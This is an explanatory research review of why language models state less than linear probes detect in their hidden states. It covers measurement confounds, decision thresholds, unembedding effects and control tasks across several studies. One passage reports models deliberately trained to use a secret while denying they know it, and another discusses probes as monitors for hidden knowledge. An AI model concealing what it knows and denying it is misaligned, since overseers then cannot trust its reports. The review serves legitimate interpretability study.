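# Why language models state less than probes detect: dividing the gap among interacting causes

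## What is the gap between what probes detect and what models say?

A probe is a small classifier trained on a language model's internal activity. When the model gives a wrong answer, a probe can often still pick out the right one. The probe-generation gap is the difference between how well a probe identifies correct answers and how well the model's own output does.

In 2023, Azaria and Mitchell found that a model's internal states tracked whether a statement was true even when its output was confidently wrong, as *Structured but Silent* (2026) recounts. Other groups have since found similar gaps with factual questions, logic problems and arithmetic. If models hold facts that their answers leave out, developers could raise accuracy without new training data, and a monitor that reads internal activity could catch errors that aren't apparent in the output. In *Inside-Out*, Gekhman, Ben David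 and colleagues (2025) also raise the safety concern that undisclosed information might surface unexpectedly. How far these implications hold depends on what causes the gap.

### How a question becomes an answer

*Inside-Out* includes the question "Which company is Volvo B58 produced by?" The Volvo B58 is a bus, and the right answer is Volvo Buses. A model turns the question into an answer in four stages, which the University of Washington's *Large Language Models* lecture slides call tokenization, embedding, transformer and unembedding.

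Tokenization cuts the text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Embedding replaces each token with a list of numbers. The transformer is a stack of layers that rewrite these lists in turn. At each layer, the list at one position takes in information from earlier positions, so the numbers at the end of the question can reflect that "B58" came right after "Volvo". A hidden state is the list of numbers at one layer and one position. Llama-3.1-8B, a mid-sized open model, has 32 layers, and each of its hidden states has 4,096 numbers.

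The unembedding, the model's last step, turns the final hidden state into a score, called a logit, for every possible next token. A standard formula converts these scores into probabilities, and a decoding rule chooses a token from them. Greedy decoding always takes the most likely token. Sampling draws one at random in proportion to the probabilities, and raising a setting called temperature makes unlikely tokens more likely to be drawn. The program adds the chosen token to the text and runs the model again until the answer is complete. "Volvo Buses" is more than one token, so its probability is the product of the probabilities of its tokens.

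When only two answers are possible, these last steps reduce to one number, the logit margin. *When Do Internal Probes Beat Reading the Answer?* (Villuri, Shaik and Doboli, 2026) expresses it as *m* = *u* · *h*, where *h* is the final hidden state and *u* is the difference between the unembedding weights for the two answer tokens, such as YES and NO. In a forced-choice test, which restricts the model to these two options, the model answers YES whenever the margin exceeds a decision threshold, normally zero. Free-form answers can depart from this rule because the model may produce neither word.

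Training sets all the weights in this chain. Vassar's *Large Language Models Part 1* (2025), another set of lecture slides, describes its core as learning to guess the next word. A model with only this training is a base model. Post-training is further training that turns a base model into an assistant, which answers questions instead of just continuing a document.

Researchers can still change a model's output after training. Prompting changes the input, for example by rewording it or adding an instruction or a few worked examples. Activation steering changes the hidden states while the model runs. In the notation of *Belief Dynamics Reveal the Dual Nature of In-Context Learning and Activation Steering* (2025), it replaces a hidden state *v* with *v* + *m* · *d*, where *d* is a direction associated with some concept and *m* here is the steering strength. One such method, inference-time intervention,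 steers along directions associated with truthfulness. Changing the decoding rule leaves the hidden states alone and alters only how output tokens are chosen.

### Where a probe reads

A probe predicts a label directly from a model's hidden state, bypassing the unembedding. To train one, researchers run the model on many examples with known labels, save the hidden state from one layer and one position, and fit a classifier, usually logistic regression. Logistic regression rescales each number in the hidden state, multiplies it by a learned weight, adds the results and a constant, and converts the total into a score between 0 and 1. *The Knowing-Saying Gap* (Goel, Bandyopadhyay and Shenk, 2026) uses a linear probe because a more flexible classifier could succeed through complicated boundaries that match no single direction in the model's activity.

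The unembedding is a linear map applied to a hidden state, as a linear probe is, but the probe has three advantages. It can use any layer, while the unembedding uses only the last. Researchers fit the probe's weights to examples labelled for the property they want to detect, whereas training fits the unembedding to predict next tokens of every sort. The probe also learns a constant from the labelled data, which gives it a well-placed threshold that the model may lack.

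The token position a probe reads matters as much as the layer. *Structured but Silent* reads the hidden state at the last token of the prompt, before the model has written anything. *LUMOS* (2026), a study that traces facts from training data to outputs, instead appends a candidate answer to the question and reads the last token of the combined text. It uses one correct and one incorrect answer for each question, trains a separate probe at every layer, and keeps the layer that does best on a development set. The *LUMOS* probe therefore only has to classify a given answer as correct or incorrect, while the model has to produce an answer to the same question unaided.

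Even a very accurate probe shows only that information is present in a form a linear classifier can use. Goel and colleagues built 1,400 short arithmetic dialogues and, in 900 of them, replaced an earlier step with a wrong result without flagging the change. They scored their probes by AUC, the chance that a randomly chosen item of one kind scores above a randomly chosen item of the other, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. In all five model variants, a probe detected the corrupted step with an AUC above 0.98, but the same probe was close to chance at predicting whether the corruption would spoil the final answer.

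### The definition in *Inside-Out*

A fair comparison of the probe and the output needs the same measure for both. Gekhman and colleagues use a scoring function, meaning any rule that uses the model to give a number to a question and a candidate answer. For each question, they collect correct answers in various wordings and plausible incorrect answers of the same type, such as other companies when the correct answer is a company. K is the fraction of all possible pairs of one correct and one incorrect answer in which the correct answer scores higher. K\* is 1 if the correct answer scores higher in every pair and 0 otherwise.

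K is similar to AUC, but it compares only answers to the same question, so a probe can't raise its K just by detecting which questions are hard for the model. Researchers usually compute AUC over a whole dataset, where detecting difficulty can produce a high score even if the probe can't tell a right answer from a wrong one.

Scoring functions are external if they use only the model's token probabilities and internal if they can also use hidden states. Under this definition, a model has hidden knowledge of a set of facts when some internal function reaches a higher average K than every external function, by a margin too large to be chance. "Knowledge" here means ranking ability and implies nothing about belief or awareness.

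The study tests three external functions. The first is generation probability, the probability that the model would produce the candidate word for word. The second adjusts this probability for length, so that long answers don't score lower merely because they have more tokens. The third is a verification score, for which the researchers show the model the question and the candidate, ask whether the candidate is correct, and take the probability it assigns to the "correct" option. The internal function is a linear probe.

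For the Volvo question, Gemma 2 9B, an open model from Google, produced these scores:

| Candidate | Correct? | Generation probability | Length-adjusted | Verification score | Probe |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BMW | no | 0.761 | 0.873 | 0.941 | 0.024 |
| BMW Group | no | 0.001 | 0.114 | 0.980 | 0.065 |
| BMW engines | no | about 0 | 0.036 | 0.245 | 0.028 |
| Stellantis | no | about 0 | 0.041 | about 0 | 0.002 |
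| Volvo | yes | 0.012 | 0.110 | 0.926 | 0.080 |
| Volvo Buses | yes | about 0 | 0.001 | 0.980 | 0.465 |
| **K** | | **3/8** | **2/8** | **5/8** | **8/8** |

Two correct answers and four incorrect ones make eight pairs. By generation probability, "Volvo" ranks above BMW Group, BMW engines and Stellantis but below BMW, and "Volvo Buses" ranks last, so K is 3/8. The question is misleading because B58 is also the name of a BMW engine. When the researchers ask the model to verify each candidate, "Volvo Buses" moves from last to a tie for first with BMW Group at 0.980, while "Volvo" still ranks below BMW and BMW Group. Ties don't count, so K is 5/8. The probe ranks both correct answers above all four wrong ones, so K and K\* are both 1.

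The probe's highest score is only 0.465, so using it as a yes-or-no judge with a cut-off of 0.5 would reject all six candidates. This doesn't affect K, which depends only on the order of the scores. But when a model answers a user, the right answer has to beat every other answer.

### How large the gap is

Gekhman and colleagues ran their main study on the post-trained versions of three open models with 7 to 9 billion parameters, Llama-3-8B, Mistral-7B and Gemma-2-9B. They tested each model on about 1,700 questions covering four relations: who someone is married to, which company makes a product, which record label represents a musician, and who wrote a book. They chose these relations because the answers are hard to guess and each question has a single clear answer. The models had to answer from memory, without documents.

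For each question, the researchers took one greedy answer and sampled 1,000 more. They added the reference answer by hand when the model had not produced it, which happened in 64% of questions. Another language model judged each candidate against the reference. The researchers checked 1,080 of its verdicts themselves and estimated that it was more than 99% accurate. They dropped the roughly 8% of questions on which every sampled answer was correct, since these had no wrong answer to compare against.

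If researchers train a probe on whatever a model gets right and wrong, most of the right answers come from questions the model can answer and most of the wrong ones from questions it can't. The probe may then learn to recognise familiar questions instead of correct answers. To avoid this, the team trained mostly on questions that the model answered correctly under greedy decoding, and paired each correct answer with a wrong one sampled from the same model. They also kept the people and things in the training questions out of the test. On a balanced test, classifiers that saw only the words of the same training examples scored about 50%, which is chance, while a probe on the hidden states of Qwen3-32B, a larger model, scored 64%, so the probe detected a real signal but not a reliable one.

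The probe had a higher K than the best external function in all twelve combinations of model and relation, and every difference was statistically significant. The probe's K was 40% higher on average, so if the best external function ranked half of all pairs correctly, the probe would rank about 70% correctly. This does not mean that models fail to state 40% of the facts they know. The study covered only four kinds of obscure facts and used questions selected to be hard, so it doesn't show that the gap is the same for factual questions in general. For some questions, the probe's top-ranked answer never appeared among the 1,000 samples.

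The gap varied widely around the average, at 57% for Gemma, 48% for Mistral and only 14% for Llama. For Qwen3-32B, which the researchers tested with fewer sampled answers to save computing time, it was 12.5%.

All these models use the same kind of unembedding, and all were tested on the same relations with the same probing recipe, so a cause built into that shared machinery ought to produce gaps of similar size. The Llama result is better evidence for several causes than the spread across models, because a single cause could simply be stronger in Gemma than in Llama. Llama's gap is small because it scores well on verification, and the probe's lead is considerably larger against the two scores based on generation. So there are at least two separate gaps, one between producing an answer and recognising it when asked, and another between recognising it when asked and what the hidden states contain.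 In Llama the first is wide and the second narrow, whereas in Gemma even the second is large.

The verification score was the best external function in all twelve combinations, so the headline 40% compares the probe with the model's judgement of a candidate supplied to it. The gap between the probe and what the model would write unprompted is larger. The definition of hidden knowledge requires the probe to beat *every* external function, but only three were tested. A better verification prompt could shrink the gap, and a better probe could widen it. Gekhman and colleagues suggest differences in training data, methods or architecture as likely reasons for the spread, but their models differ in all of these at once.

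### Four candidate causes

The hidden states may contain an answer that the model loses at the output step, because of either the unembedding or the decision threshold. If the threshold is misplaced, the logit margin should still rank right answers above wrong ones, and one fixed correction to the output scores should fix the answers without access to the hidden states. Villuri and colleagues tested a 0.6-billion-parameter model on 1,200 logical conclusions, half of them invalid. The model answered YES to all of them, yet its YES–NO margin separated valid from invalid conclusions with an AUC of 0.89. If the unembedding weights fail to read out the answer, the margin should separate right from wrong answers only about as well as chance, and correcting the output scores would not help.

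In recall failure, the model has stored the fact during training, but an ordinary question does not bring it back. *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?* (Calderon, Ben-David et al., 2026) gives the example of a model that can say where Oasis played its first gig but not which band played its first gig at that club. The paper calls a fact encoded if the model can reproduce it in at least one context like those it was trained on. If recall failure is the cause, errors should cluster on rare facts and reversed questions, and the model should still recognise the right answer in a multiple-choice list. Thinking, meaning text the model generates before answering, should also recover some of the lost facts. *Thinking to Recall* (Gekhman, Aharoni et al., 2026) found that it lets models recall answers that are otherwise effectively out of reach, even for simple questions with no steps to work through. Recall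 failure would also account for much of the gap between generation and verification in Llama, since verification gives the model the answer it could not retrieve.

A base model learns by predicting the next word, so it may imitate typical writers, including their common mistakes. If so, its wrong answers should be popular misconceptions, and a prompt that implies a careful expert as the author should change them. Imitation should cause the most errors where many people have written the same wrong thing, and recall failure where hardly anyone has written about the fact at all. This difference helps to separate the two causes, but a single error can fit both. Writers who mention a B58 may mostly mean the BMW engine, in which case Gemma's answer "BMW" would be an imitation. It is just as possible that Gemma stores the maker of the bus and cannot retrieve it from this wording.

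Post-training may change what a model states while leaving what it stores largely intact. If so, a probe should give similar results on a base model and its post-trained version, even though the two give users different answers. Training can create such a gap deliberately. *Eliciting Secret Knowledge from Language Models* (2025) describes models trained to use a secret while denying that they knew it. One of them was meant to pick its secret word every time it was asked to give hints for any word it liked. It is less clear whether ordinary post-training creates a gap by accident, and *Inside-Out* cannot settle the question because it studied only post-trained models. Even a direct comparison with base models would show only the combined effects of post-training, which can also move a decision threshold or make stored facts easier to recall.

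## How much of the gap comes from the way it is measured?

Part of the gap can come from the experiment rather than from the four candidate causes, which all lie inside the model. Researchers train the probe on labelled examples but usually question the model without giving it any. They often give the probe a finished answer to judge, while the model has to produce one. A probe can also score well by detecting something visible in the text itself, such as an answer that breaks off halfway. Researchers need to subtract these effects from the gap before dividing the rest among the four causes.

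### Labelled examples for the probe only

*Cognitive Dissonance* (Liu, Casper and colleagues, 2023) made an early comparison between models' answers and probes. It tested GPT2-XL and GPT-J, two small and now outdated models, on three sets of two-way questions. BoolQ has yes-or-no questions from search queries, SciQ has science exam questions cut down to the right answer and one wrong one, and CREAK has true and false statements by crowd workers. The model's answer was whichever option it gave the higher probability. The probe was a linear classifier on the final layer's hidden state, trained on each dataset's own training questions.

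| Dataset | Model | Model's own answer (% right) | Probe (% right) | Probe's lead (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BoolQ | GPT2-XL | 61.8 | 62.9 | 1.1 |
| BoolQ | GPT-J | 61.8 | 62.5 | 0.7 |
| SciQ | GPT2-XL | 76.1 | 78.8 | 2.7 |
| SciQ | GPT-J | 84.1 | 88.6 | 4.5 |
| CREAK | GPT2-XL | 51.1 | 63.5 | 12.4 |
| CREAK | GPT-J | 50.4 | 71.0 | 20.6 |

The probes' large leads are all on CREAK, where the models' own answers were barely better than chance. Each experiment used a single prompt, and Liu and colleagues thought better prompts probably existed, especially for CREAK. Some of the 20-point lead may therefore come from the choice of prompt.

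"Cognitive Dissonance" (Liu et al., 2023) sorts disagreements between probes and outputs by how confident each one is. In confabulation, the output is confident and wrong while the probe is unsure. In "deception", both are confident, but the probe is right and the output is wrong. The term comes from earlier work and does not imply intent. In heterogeneity, the probe does better on some questions and the output on others. Only "deception" fits the idea that a model holds the right answer but states a wrong one. It was common only on CREAK, where the probe also made many errors. On BoolQ and SciQ, the output was right and the probe wrong nearly as often as the reverse.

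Confabulation favours the probe because the probe is better calibrated, meaning its confidence more closely matches how often it is right. About 70% of the answers that a well-calibrated classifier rates at 70% are correct. GPT-J's outputs were reasonably calibrated on SciQ but poorly calibrated on the other two datasets. When the output is confident in a wrong answer, the probe might put 55% on the right one, which counts as fully correct when measuring accuracy. The probe's lead in such cases is weak evidence that the model firmly holds answers it fails to state.

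Heterogeneity shows up when the probe and the output are combined. A weighted average of their probabilities beat the probe alone in four of the six cases, and raised GPT-J from 88.6% to 90.5% on SciQ. The improvement implies that the output conveyed something the probe did not detect.

Liu and colleagues also tested how much the labelled examples mattered by fine-tuning GPT2-XL on correct question-and-answer pairs. The fine-tuned model's own answers beat the probe by 6.9 points on SciQ and 4.0 points on CREAK, while the probe stayed ahead by 1.7 points on BoolQ. The comparison is imperfect because fine-tuning changes the model and may teach it new facts. Still, labelled examples improved the output more than the probe on two of the three datasets, so a probe's lead over the output of a model that hasn't been fine-tuned is weak evidence that the model holds facts it can't state.

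A closer match is to leave the model unchanged and train the same kind of classifier on its output scores. Ravulapalli and Chadha (2026) show why this matters with a small example in *Decodable In-Context State and Model Output Across Training*. Suppose a model chooses between answers A and B. Its score for A is always 0, and its score for B is −1 when B is right and −2 when A is right. The model always picks A. A probe on the hidden state could be right every time the model is wrong, but so could anyone who looked at the score for B. The probe can therefore beat the model's choice even if the scores haven't lost any information.

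They then ran the comparison on Pythia-1.4B, a small open model with public checkpoints from different stages of training. Each prompt paired six names with six tasks and asked for one name's task. On the 193 questions that the fully trained model got wrong, a classifier on the final hidden state found the right task 14.0% of the time, and one on the output scores did so 18.1% of the time. A stricter measure, which takes the classifiers' confidence into account, showed no detectable difference. The experiment is weak evidence about stored facts because the classifiers had only 20 training examples per possible answer and the information was in the prompt, not in the model's memory. Unlike most probing studies, though, it removes the training advantage.

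### Judging an answer against producing one

Guessing gets a probe 50% on a balanced test of sorting answers into right and wrong, but gets a model almost nothing when it has to name the author of an obscure book. Comparing the two percentages directly therefore overstates how much the probe detects. Gekhman and colleagues make the related point that detecting that one answer is wrong does not imply having the right one.

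Their results also allow an estimate of how much supplying the right answer raises accuracy. Across their three models, greedy decoding answered 21.2% of questions correctly. Choosing the answer the probe scored highest among 1,000 samples raised accuracy to 23.7%. Also adding the reference answer to the candidates wherever the model had not produced it raised accuracy to 32.0%. So 8.3 of the 10.8 points gained came from supplying the right answer. Choosing the sampled answer with the highest generation probability, which needs no probe, gave 22.3%.

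The 8.3 points are a real result, because the probe did rank those answers first, and they may well reflect recall failure. But they measure recognition, so it would be a mistake to count them as answers the model had ready and lost at the output step.

### Clues in the text

A probe on a written answer can pick up its length, its format or whether it is complete, because the hidden states encode all of these. Villuri and colleagues examined this setting before they built their YES/NO verification test. They asked models to write out the conclusions of logic problems, had two other language models grade them, and trained probes on the hidden states of the model that wrote them. For comparison, they trained a classifier on ten features of the visible answer, such as its length and completeness.

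For the model with 4 billion parameters, the ten features reached an AUC of 0.947 under strict grading and 0.970 under lenient grading, while the hidden-state probes reached 0.818 and 0.837, respectively. Combining the two gave no improvement. The explanation is that these models mostly failed by writing fragments and half-finished conclusions, so a reader could see most of the errors.

The labels caused another problem. Many studies decide automatically whether an answer is correct, for instance by counting the keywords it shares with a reference. By this rule 15.7% of the answers were correct, compared with 5.5% under the graders' strict standard. Keyword overlap depends partly on the answer's wording, so anything that tracks wording can predict the label, even when the label is wrong. The probes scored 0.856 on the keyword labels, and the ten visible features scored 0.870. Researchers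 often try to rule out shortcuts by testing a probe on material unlike its training data, but the false signal survived these transfer tests too. Villuri and colleagues conclude that this standard design can't show that the hidden states contain anything extra, not that the hidden states are empty.

Artificial statements give probes a different kind of clue. Azaria and Mitchell's 2023 study made many of its false statements by putting a random wrong term into a true sentence, as in "The zebra uses flying for locomotion". *Are the Hidden States Hiding Something?* (Servedio, De Bellis et al., 2025) closely reproduced the 2023 results. On topics left out of its training, a probe on Llama 2-7B was right about 83% of the time at its best layer. A classifier on the hidden states of BERT, an older text model, reached only 54%, so the wording alone did not reveal the answers.

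The probes did less well on sentences written by a model. On sentences by OPT-6.7B, another open model, accuracy at the best layer was about 64%, and it rose to 73% only when the researchers moved the probe's cut-off to about 0.89. A misplaced threshold can therefore make a probe less accurate on unfamiliar material, as it can a model's output. Servedio and colleagues only partly confirmed the earlier findings when they tested more plausible false statements and answers that the models produced themselves.

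Many probes read only the question and predict whether the model will get it right, which they can do by recognising hard questions. *Quantifying Genuine Awareness in Hallucination Prediction Beyond Question-Side Shortcuts* (Seo, Lee and Yeo, 2025) measured this effect with sBERT, a text encoder with 22.7 million parameters and no access to the model under test. From the question alone, sBERT predicted whether Llama-3-8B would answer correctly with an AUC between 0.67 and 0.83 on six datasets. On ParaRel, where sBERT did best, a probe on Llama's own hidden states reached 0.89. On subject areas absent from training, sBERT fell to 0.58 and the probe to 0.70. The probe's lead roughly doubled, so some of its signal comes from the model.

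*Masked by Consensus* (Ashuach, Gretz and colleagues, 2026) reached a similar result by predicting one model's errors from another model's hidden states. On ordinary test sets, this worked about as well as using the model's own hidden states, largely because models tend to fail on the same questions. The models agreed on about 80% of the factual questions. On questions where two models disagreed, a model's own hidden states predicted its errors slightly better for facts but no better for mathematics. On the trivia dataset TriviaQA, the advantage in AUC was between 0.015 and 0.034.

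Comparing a right and a wrong answer to the same question prevents a probe from relying on the question's difficulty. Kirin (2026), in *Operational Proto-Introspection in Looped Language Models*, did this for a 2.6-billion-parameter model on synthetic logic problems, using only the start of its reasoning, before it had stated an answer. The probe scored the correct attempt higher in 74% of 73 pairs. A language model fine-tuned to read the same text did about as well, so the text alone carried much of the signal. *From Hidden States to Stated Confidence* (2026) also found that a probe's AUC for answers to the same question was above chance but lower than its overall AUC. Counting how often each answer appeared among ten samples worked about as well as the probe.

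According to *Do LLMs Really Know What They Don't Know?* (2025), the hidden states that probes read mainly reflect whether a model is drawing on stored knowledge, not whether its answer is true. If so, a probe will have trouble catching a wrong answer that comes from the same recall process as a right one. Such errors are more common on popular topics, where models are also most likely to imitate widespread mistakes.

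### Control tasks

A probe may also learn its task from the labels instead of finding the answer in the hidden states. *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks* (Hewitt and Liang, 2019) introduces control tasks to test for this. Its probes predict each word's part of speech from the hidden states of ELMo, an older language model. In the control task, each word in the vocabulary instead gets a random tag that stays the same wherever the word appears. The hidden states can't encode these invented tags, so a probe can succeed only by memorising which word has which tag.

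A linear probe scored 97.2% on the real task and 71.2% on a control task with meaningless labels. A small neural network, which is a more flexible probe, scored 97.3% and 92.8%. The real-task scores alone don't show that the neural network does almost as well on meaningless labels. Hewitt and Liang call the difference between a probe's two scores its selectivity, which is 26.0 points for the linear probe and 4.5 for the neural network.

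Newer work adapts the control to the shortcut researchers suspect. In *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026), probes predict which hidden states from a model's written reasoning will help it answer directly. States from earlier in the reasoning help more often, so a probe could do well just by detecting position. The control shuffles the labels among states at the same position, which leaves position as the only useful clue. The real probes' AUC was higher than the control's by an average of 0.284 in Llama 3.1 8B and 0.263 in Qwen 2.5 7B.

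*Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (2020) argues that choosing the most selective probe means choosing one that is bad at memorising, even when a more complex probe would extract more of what the hidden states contain. This is a good reason not to pick probes by selectivity, but a high score on random labels is still a warning. For the probe-generation gap, control tasks have a more serious limit. They can expose a probe that memorises but not one that detects answer length, because length really is in the hidden states. Testing for that requires a rival classifier restricted to visible features, like the one Villuri and colleagues trained.

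### Information that the model does not use

Even when a probe finds a real signal, the model may not rely on it. *Probing the Probing Paradigm* (2020) compared models trained on tasks that required a linguistic property, such as tense, with models trained on tasks that didn't. Probes recovered the property about equally well from both.

Sharma, Dawes and Raval (2026), in *Dissociating Decodability and Causal Use in Bracket-Sequence Transformers*, tested use directly by removing information from very small, two-layer transformers trained to close nested brackets in the right order. Probes could estimate from the hidden states how many brackets were open at each point. Removing the directions that the probes relied on didn't reduce accuracy at all on the harder versions of the task. Cutting the single link through which a closing bracket takes in information from its opening partner reduced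 accuracy on widely separated pairs by 97 percentage points, while cutting a random link lowered it by 1.4 points. Further tests suggested that the removed information does help to set up the link between partners, so it isn't entirely unused. But the probe scores didn't show which information mattered most.

If a correctness signal is a by-product that later layers never use, the probe-generation gap doesn't reflect a failure at the output step, because the signal never reaches that step. A monitor outside the model could still use it. Steering can show that a direction can change the answer. In the final version of Pythia-1.4B, Ravulapalli and Chadha repaired 174 of 271 errors by pushing the hidden state towards the probe's answer, compared with 21 when they used a random direction. They note that this doesn't show that the model uses the same direction when nobody intervenes.

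### Which objections *Inside-Out* answers

Gekhman and colleagues designed their study to address several of these problems. Question difficulty and misplaced thresholds do not affect their measure, K, and the team kept the test facts out of the probe's training data.

The team sampled wrong answers from the model's own mistakes instead of inventing them. The model usually assigns invented answers very low probability, so a probe trained on them might learn to detect improbability instead of error. Including generation probability among the rival scores guards against the same problem, since a probe that had learned only to track that probability would not beat it by much.

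The formal definition of knowledge covers every wording of a question, but the experiment used one wording per fact to save computing time. Some of the gap could therefore come from sensitivity to phrasing, which another prompt might remove. The study also doesn't test whether the model uses what the probe detects. And because the researchers added reference answers by hand, comparing the probe with generation compares recognizing an answer with producing one. Only the verification score can be compared directly with the probe, since it also judges a supplied candidate.

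The probe learned from 2,000 labelled questions, while even the verification score came straight from the model's answer to one prompt, with no training. Separating the value of the hidden states from the value of the labels would have required fine-tuning the model to verify answers on the same 2,000 questions, or at least training a classifier on its output scores. The missing comparison is the most serious remaining problem, because labelled examples were enough to reverse the probe's lead on two of Liu and colleagues' three datasets. It matters most for Llama, whose 14% gap is the smallest and so the easiest for a trained baseline to close. Gemma's 57% gap would be harder to explain this way, but without that baseline we can't tell how much of either gap would remain.

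## How much of the answer is lost at the output step?

The output step is the easiest of the four causes to test, because only a few calculations follow the final hidden state and researchers can inspect each one. These run from the unembedding through the logit margin and the decision threshold to the printed text. For an answer of several tokens, researchers also add the tokens' log-probabilities to score the whole string.

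Each calculation uses only the result of the one before it, so it can discard information about the right answer but cannot add any. The final hidden state holds thousands of numbers, the margin is one number, and the YES or NO answer is one bit.

### An unembedding that has not caught up

A model learns its unembedding along with its other weights, so early in training the unembedding may not read out information that the hidden states contain. In *Learning to Read Out*, He, Shen and colleagues (2026) took the hidden state that Pythia-1B produced for "The keys to the cabinet" after 1,000 training steps. The unembedding from that step scored "is" above "are", but the fully trained unembedding scored "are" higher on the same hidden state.

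In Pythia-6.9B, a probe could detect almost perfectly by step 512 whether the subject of a sentence was singular or plural, while the model's choice of verb was still at chance. To find out whether an unembedding that learns slowly causes such gaps, He and colleagues trained small models with 31 million parameters that differed only in how fast the unembedding learned. The slower the unembedding learned, the larger the early gap between the probe and the output. The gap closed by step 1,024 at normal and higher speeds, and by step 2,048 at a quarter of the normal speed.

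This is direct evidence that the unembedding alone can create a probe-generation gap, although each setting had only one training run. The unembedding probably explains little of the gap in finished models, because once it had settled, the output caught up with the probe on several tasks, all of them choices between two words.

### A misplaced threshold

Finished models can still have a badly placed threshold, and the YES/NO test by Villuri and colleagues shows how much damage this does. They took 600 short arguments from an existing dataset, which sets 30 proof structures in 20 topics, and gave each a false conclusion that differed from the true one by a single edit, such as a negation or two swapped names. Each argument appeared once with each conclusion. The prompt listed the premises and the conclusion, then asked for a one-word answer on whether the conclusion followed.

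Qwen3-0.6B answered YES all 1,200 times, so it was right exactly 50% of the time. It still answered YES every time after the researchers swapped the order of the options. The YES–NO margin, which required no training, had an AUC of 0.887, and a probe on the hidden states reached 0.964 on proof structures absent from the probe's training data.

The YES logit exceeded the NO logit on every trial, including those with invalid conclusions, and the margin averaged 4.6 standard deviations above the threshold of zero. Valid conclusions tended to have higher margins than invalid ones. The researchers then fitted one parameter, a new threshold, on 29 of the 30 proof structures and tested it on the one left out, repeating this for each structure. Counting an answer as YES only when the margin exceeded about 2.93 raised accuracy from 50.0% to 81.0%.

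The labels contributed very little to this correction. Setting the threshold at the median margin, which requires knowing only that half the conclusions are valid, also gave 81.0%. The experiment therefore avoids the main weakness of *Inside-Out*, which did not correct its output scores.

These results allow a rough division of the gap. The probe was right on 89.8% of trials, 39.8 points more than the model's answers. The new threshold recovered 31.0 of those points, or 78%. The remaining 8.8 points are lost somewhere between the hidden state that the probe read, at layer 18, and the margin, partly because the unembedding reads a slightly worse direction than the probe does. Along the probe's direction, the averages for valid and invalid conclusions were 2.28 standard deviations apart, compared with 1.72 along the unembedding's. In the 4-billion-parameter model, the two directions separated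 the conclusions equally well.

A threshold fitted for one prompt only partly carries over to another. With a different wording, the corrected accuracy was 77% to 83% if the margin's offset was similar and 63% to 75% if the offset differed by two standard deviations. The offset varies with the prompt, and worked examples can recentre the margin. The base version of the model also has an offset.

Changing the decision threshold can't fix some errors, because it doesn't change how the model ranks the examples. When the researchers asked for "B" if the conclusion followed and "A" otherwise, the 4-billion-parameter model's margin had an AUC of 0.03 under one ordering of the options, meaning it ranked nearly every pair of valid and invalid conclusions the wrong way round. The model had separated valid from invalid conclusions but matched them to the wrong letters.

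### Miscalibration, misalignment and absence

Villuri and colleagues use the margin and the probe together to sort cases in which a model's answers are no better than chance:

| Regime | Margin AUC | Probe AUC | What can help |
|---|---|---|---|
| Miscalibration | high | high | one fixed correction to the output scores |
| Misalignment | near 0.5 | high | access to the hidden states |
| Absence | low | low | nothing at the output step |

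Qwen3-0.6B's logic results mostly reflect miscalibration, with a little misalignment. To check that the method could also return a negative result, the researchers built a maze task. An ant starts at the origin and makes a series of moves such as "3 units left", and the candidate answer states where it ends up. Every false position is the true endpoint of some other path with the same number of moves, so the candidate alone doesn't show whether it is correct. A probe given only the candidate scored exactly 0.500.

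The logic task needed this control because some false conclusions look implausible on their own. A probe that read only the conclusion, with the premises removed, still reached 0.817. When the false conclusion only swapped who did what to whom, the same probe fell to 0.592, while the probe that could also read the premises reached 0.915. So the model uses the premises, but less than the 0.964 suggests.

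On paths of four to six moves, the 0.6-billion-parameter model again answered YES every time. The margin's AUC was 0.538 and the probe's was 0.581, so there was almost nothing to recover. On paths of two or three moves, the margin reached 0.587 and the probe 0.704, which weakens the claim that most hidden information is already in the output scores. The probe's lead of about 0.12 is larger than on the logic task, and a better threshold could gain very little because the margin is so close to chance. Where the model had only partly worked out the answer, the margin missed more of the information the probe found.

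### From scores to printed text

Larger models mostly fixed the threshold on the logic task, but the 8-billion-parameter model had a new problem.

| Measure | 0.6B | 4B | 8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Probe (AUC) | 0.964 | 0.989 | 0.989 |
| Margin (AUC) | 0.887 | 0.979 | 0.980 |
| Forced-choice accuracy | 50.0% | 92.3% | 94.3% |
| Free-form accuracy | 50.0% | 93.2% | 84.8% |
| Accuracy with a fitted threshold | 81.0% | 92.7% | 94.2% |

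The 8-billion-parameter model did worse than the 4-billion one when it wrote its answer freely, but not when the researchers restricted it to YES or NO. It wrote neither word in 113 of its 1,200 free-form replies, and these counted as wrong. It was right in 93.7% of the others, so nearly all of the drop came from the reply format. Researchers who scored only the free-form text would find a gap of about ten points between the probe and the output and could easily mistake it for hidden knowledge.

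At 4 billion parameters, the probe's advantage is small. It was right on about 52 (63.4%) of the 82 trials that the model got wrong. But its overall accuracy was 95.0% against the model's 93.2%, a net gain of only about 22 trials, so it must also have been wrong on about 30 that the model got right.

The opposite mismatch occurs when researchers record the scores and ignore the text. Many multiple-choice tests count the option letter with the highest first-token probability as the model's answer. *My Answer is C* (2024) found that this is a poor guide to what post-trained models go on to write, especially when they are likely to refuse. *Look at the Text* (2024) found that the written answers generally scored better on MMLU, a broad exam-style benchmark. Comparing a probe with first-token scores can therefore show a gap that doesn't appear in the answers users read.

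### Answers longer than one token

Some answers take several tokens, and the model's score for the whole string can be wrong even when its score for the first token is informative. *Wrong Prediction, Right Answer* (Yan, Wang and Pan, 2026) separated these two scores on logic puzzles with three possible answers (true, false and unknown), where guessing gives 33.3% accuracy. A typical puzzle uses invented words, such as "Ivo is a marn. Every marn is a pavo", and asks whether Ivo has a property that follows after one or two steps.

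They compared four ways of reading the answer from Qwen3.5-9B, a post-trained model. The probe read the hidden state just before the answer. The label scores came from the model's own unembedding at the same position. The full string scores covered the answer word and the closing tag that the prompt format required. The fourth method added a fixed correction to the string scores.

| Reading | Puzzles like the probe's training set | Reworded puzzles |
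|---|---|---|
| Probe | 97.2% | 83.0% |
| Label scores | 57.3% | 57.4% |
| Full string score | 33.3% | 33.3% |
| Full string score, corrected | – | 60.2% |

On the familiar puzzles, accuracy falls by 39.9 points between the hidden state and the label scores, and by another 24.0 points between the label scores and the full string. Yan and colleagues conclude that information is lost both at the unembedding and when the model adds up the string, but the drops in accuracy don't establish that the information is gone.

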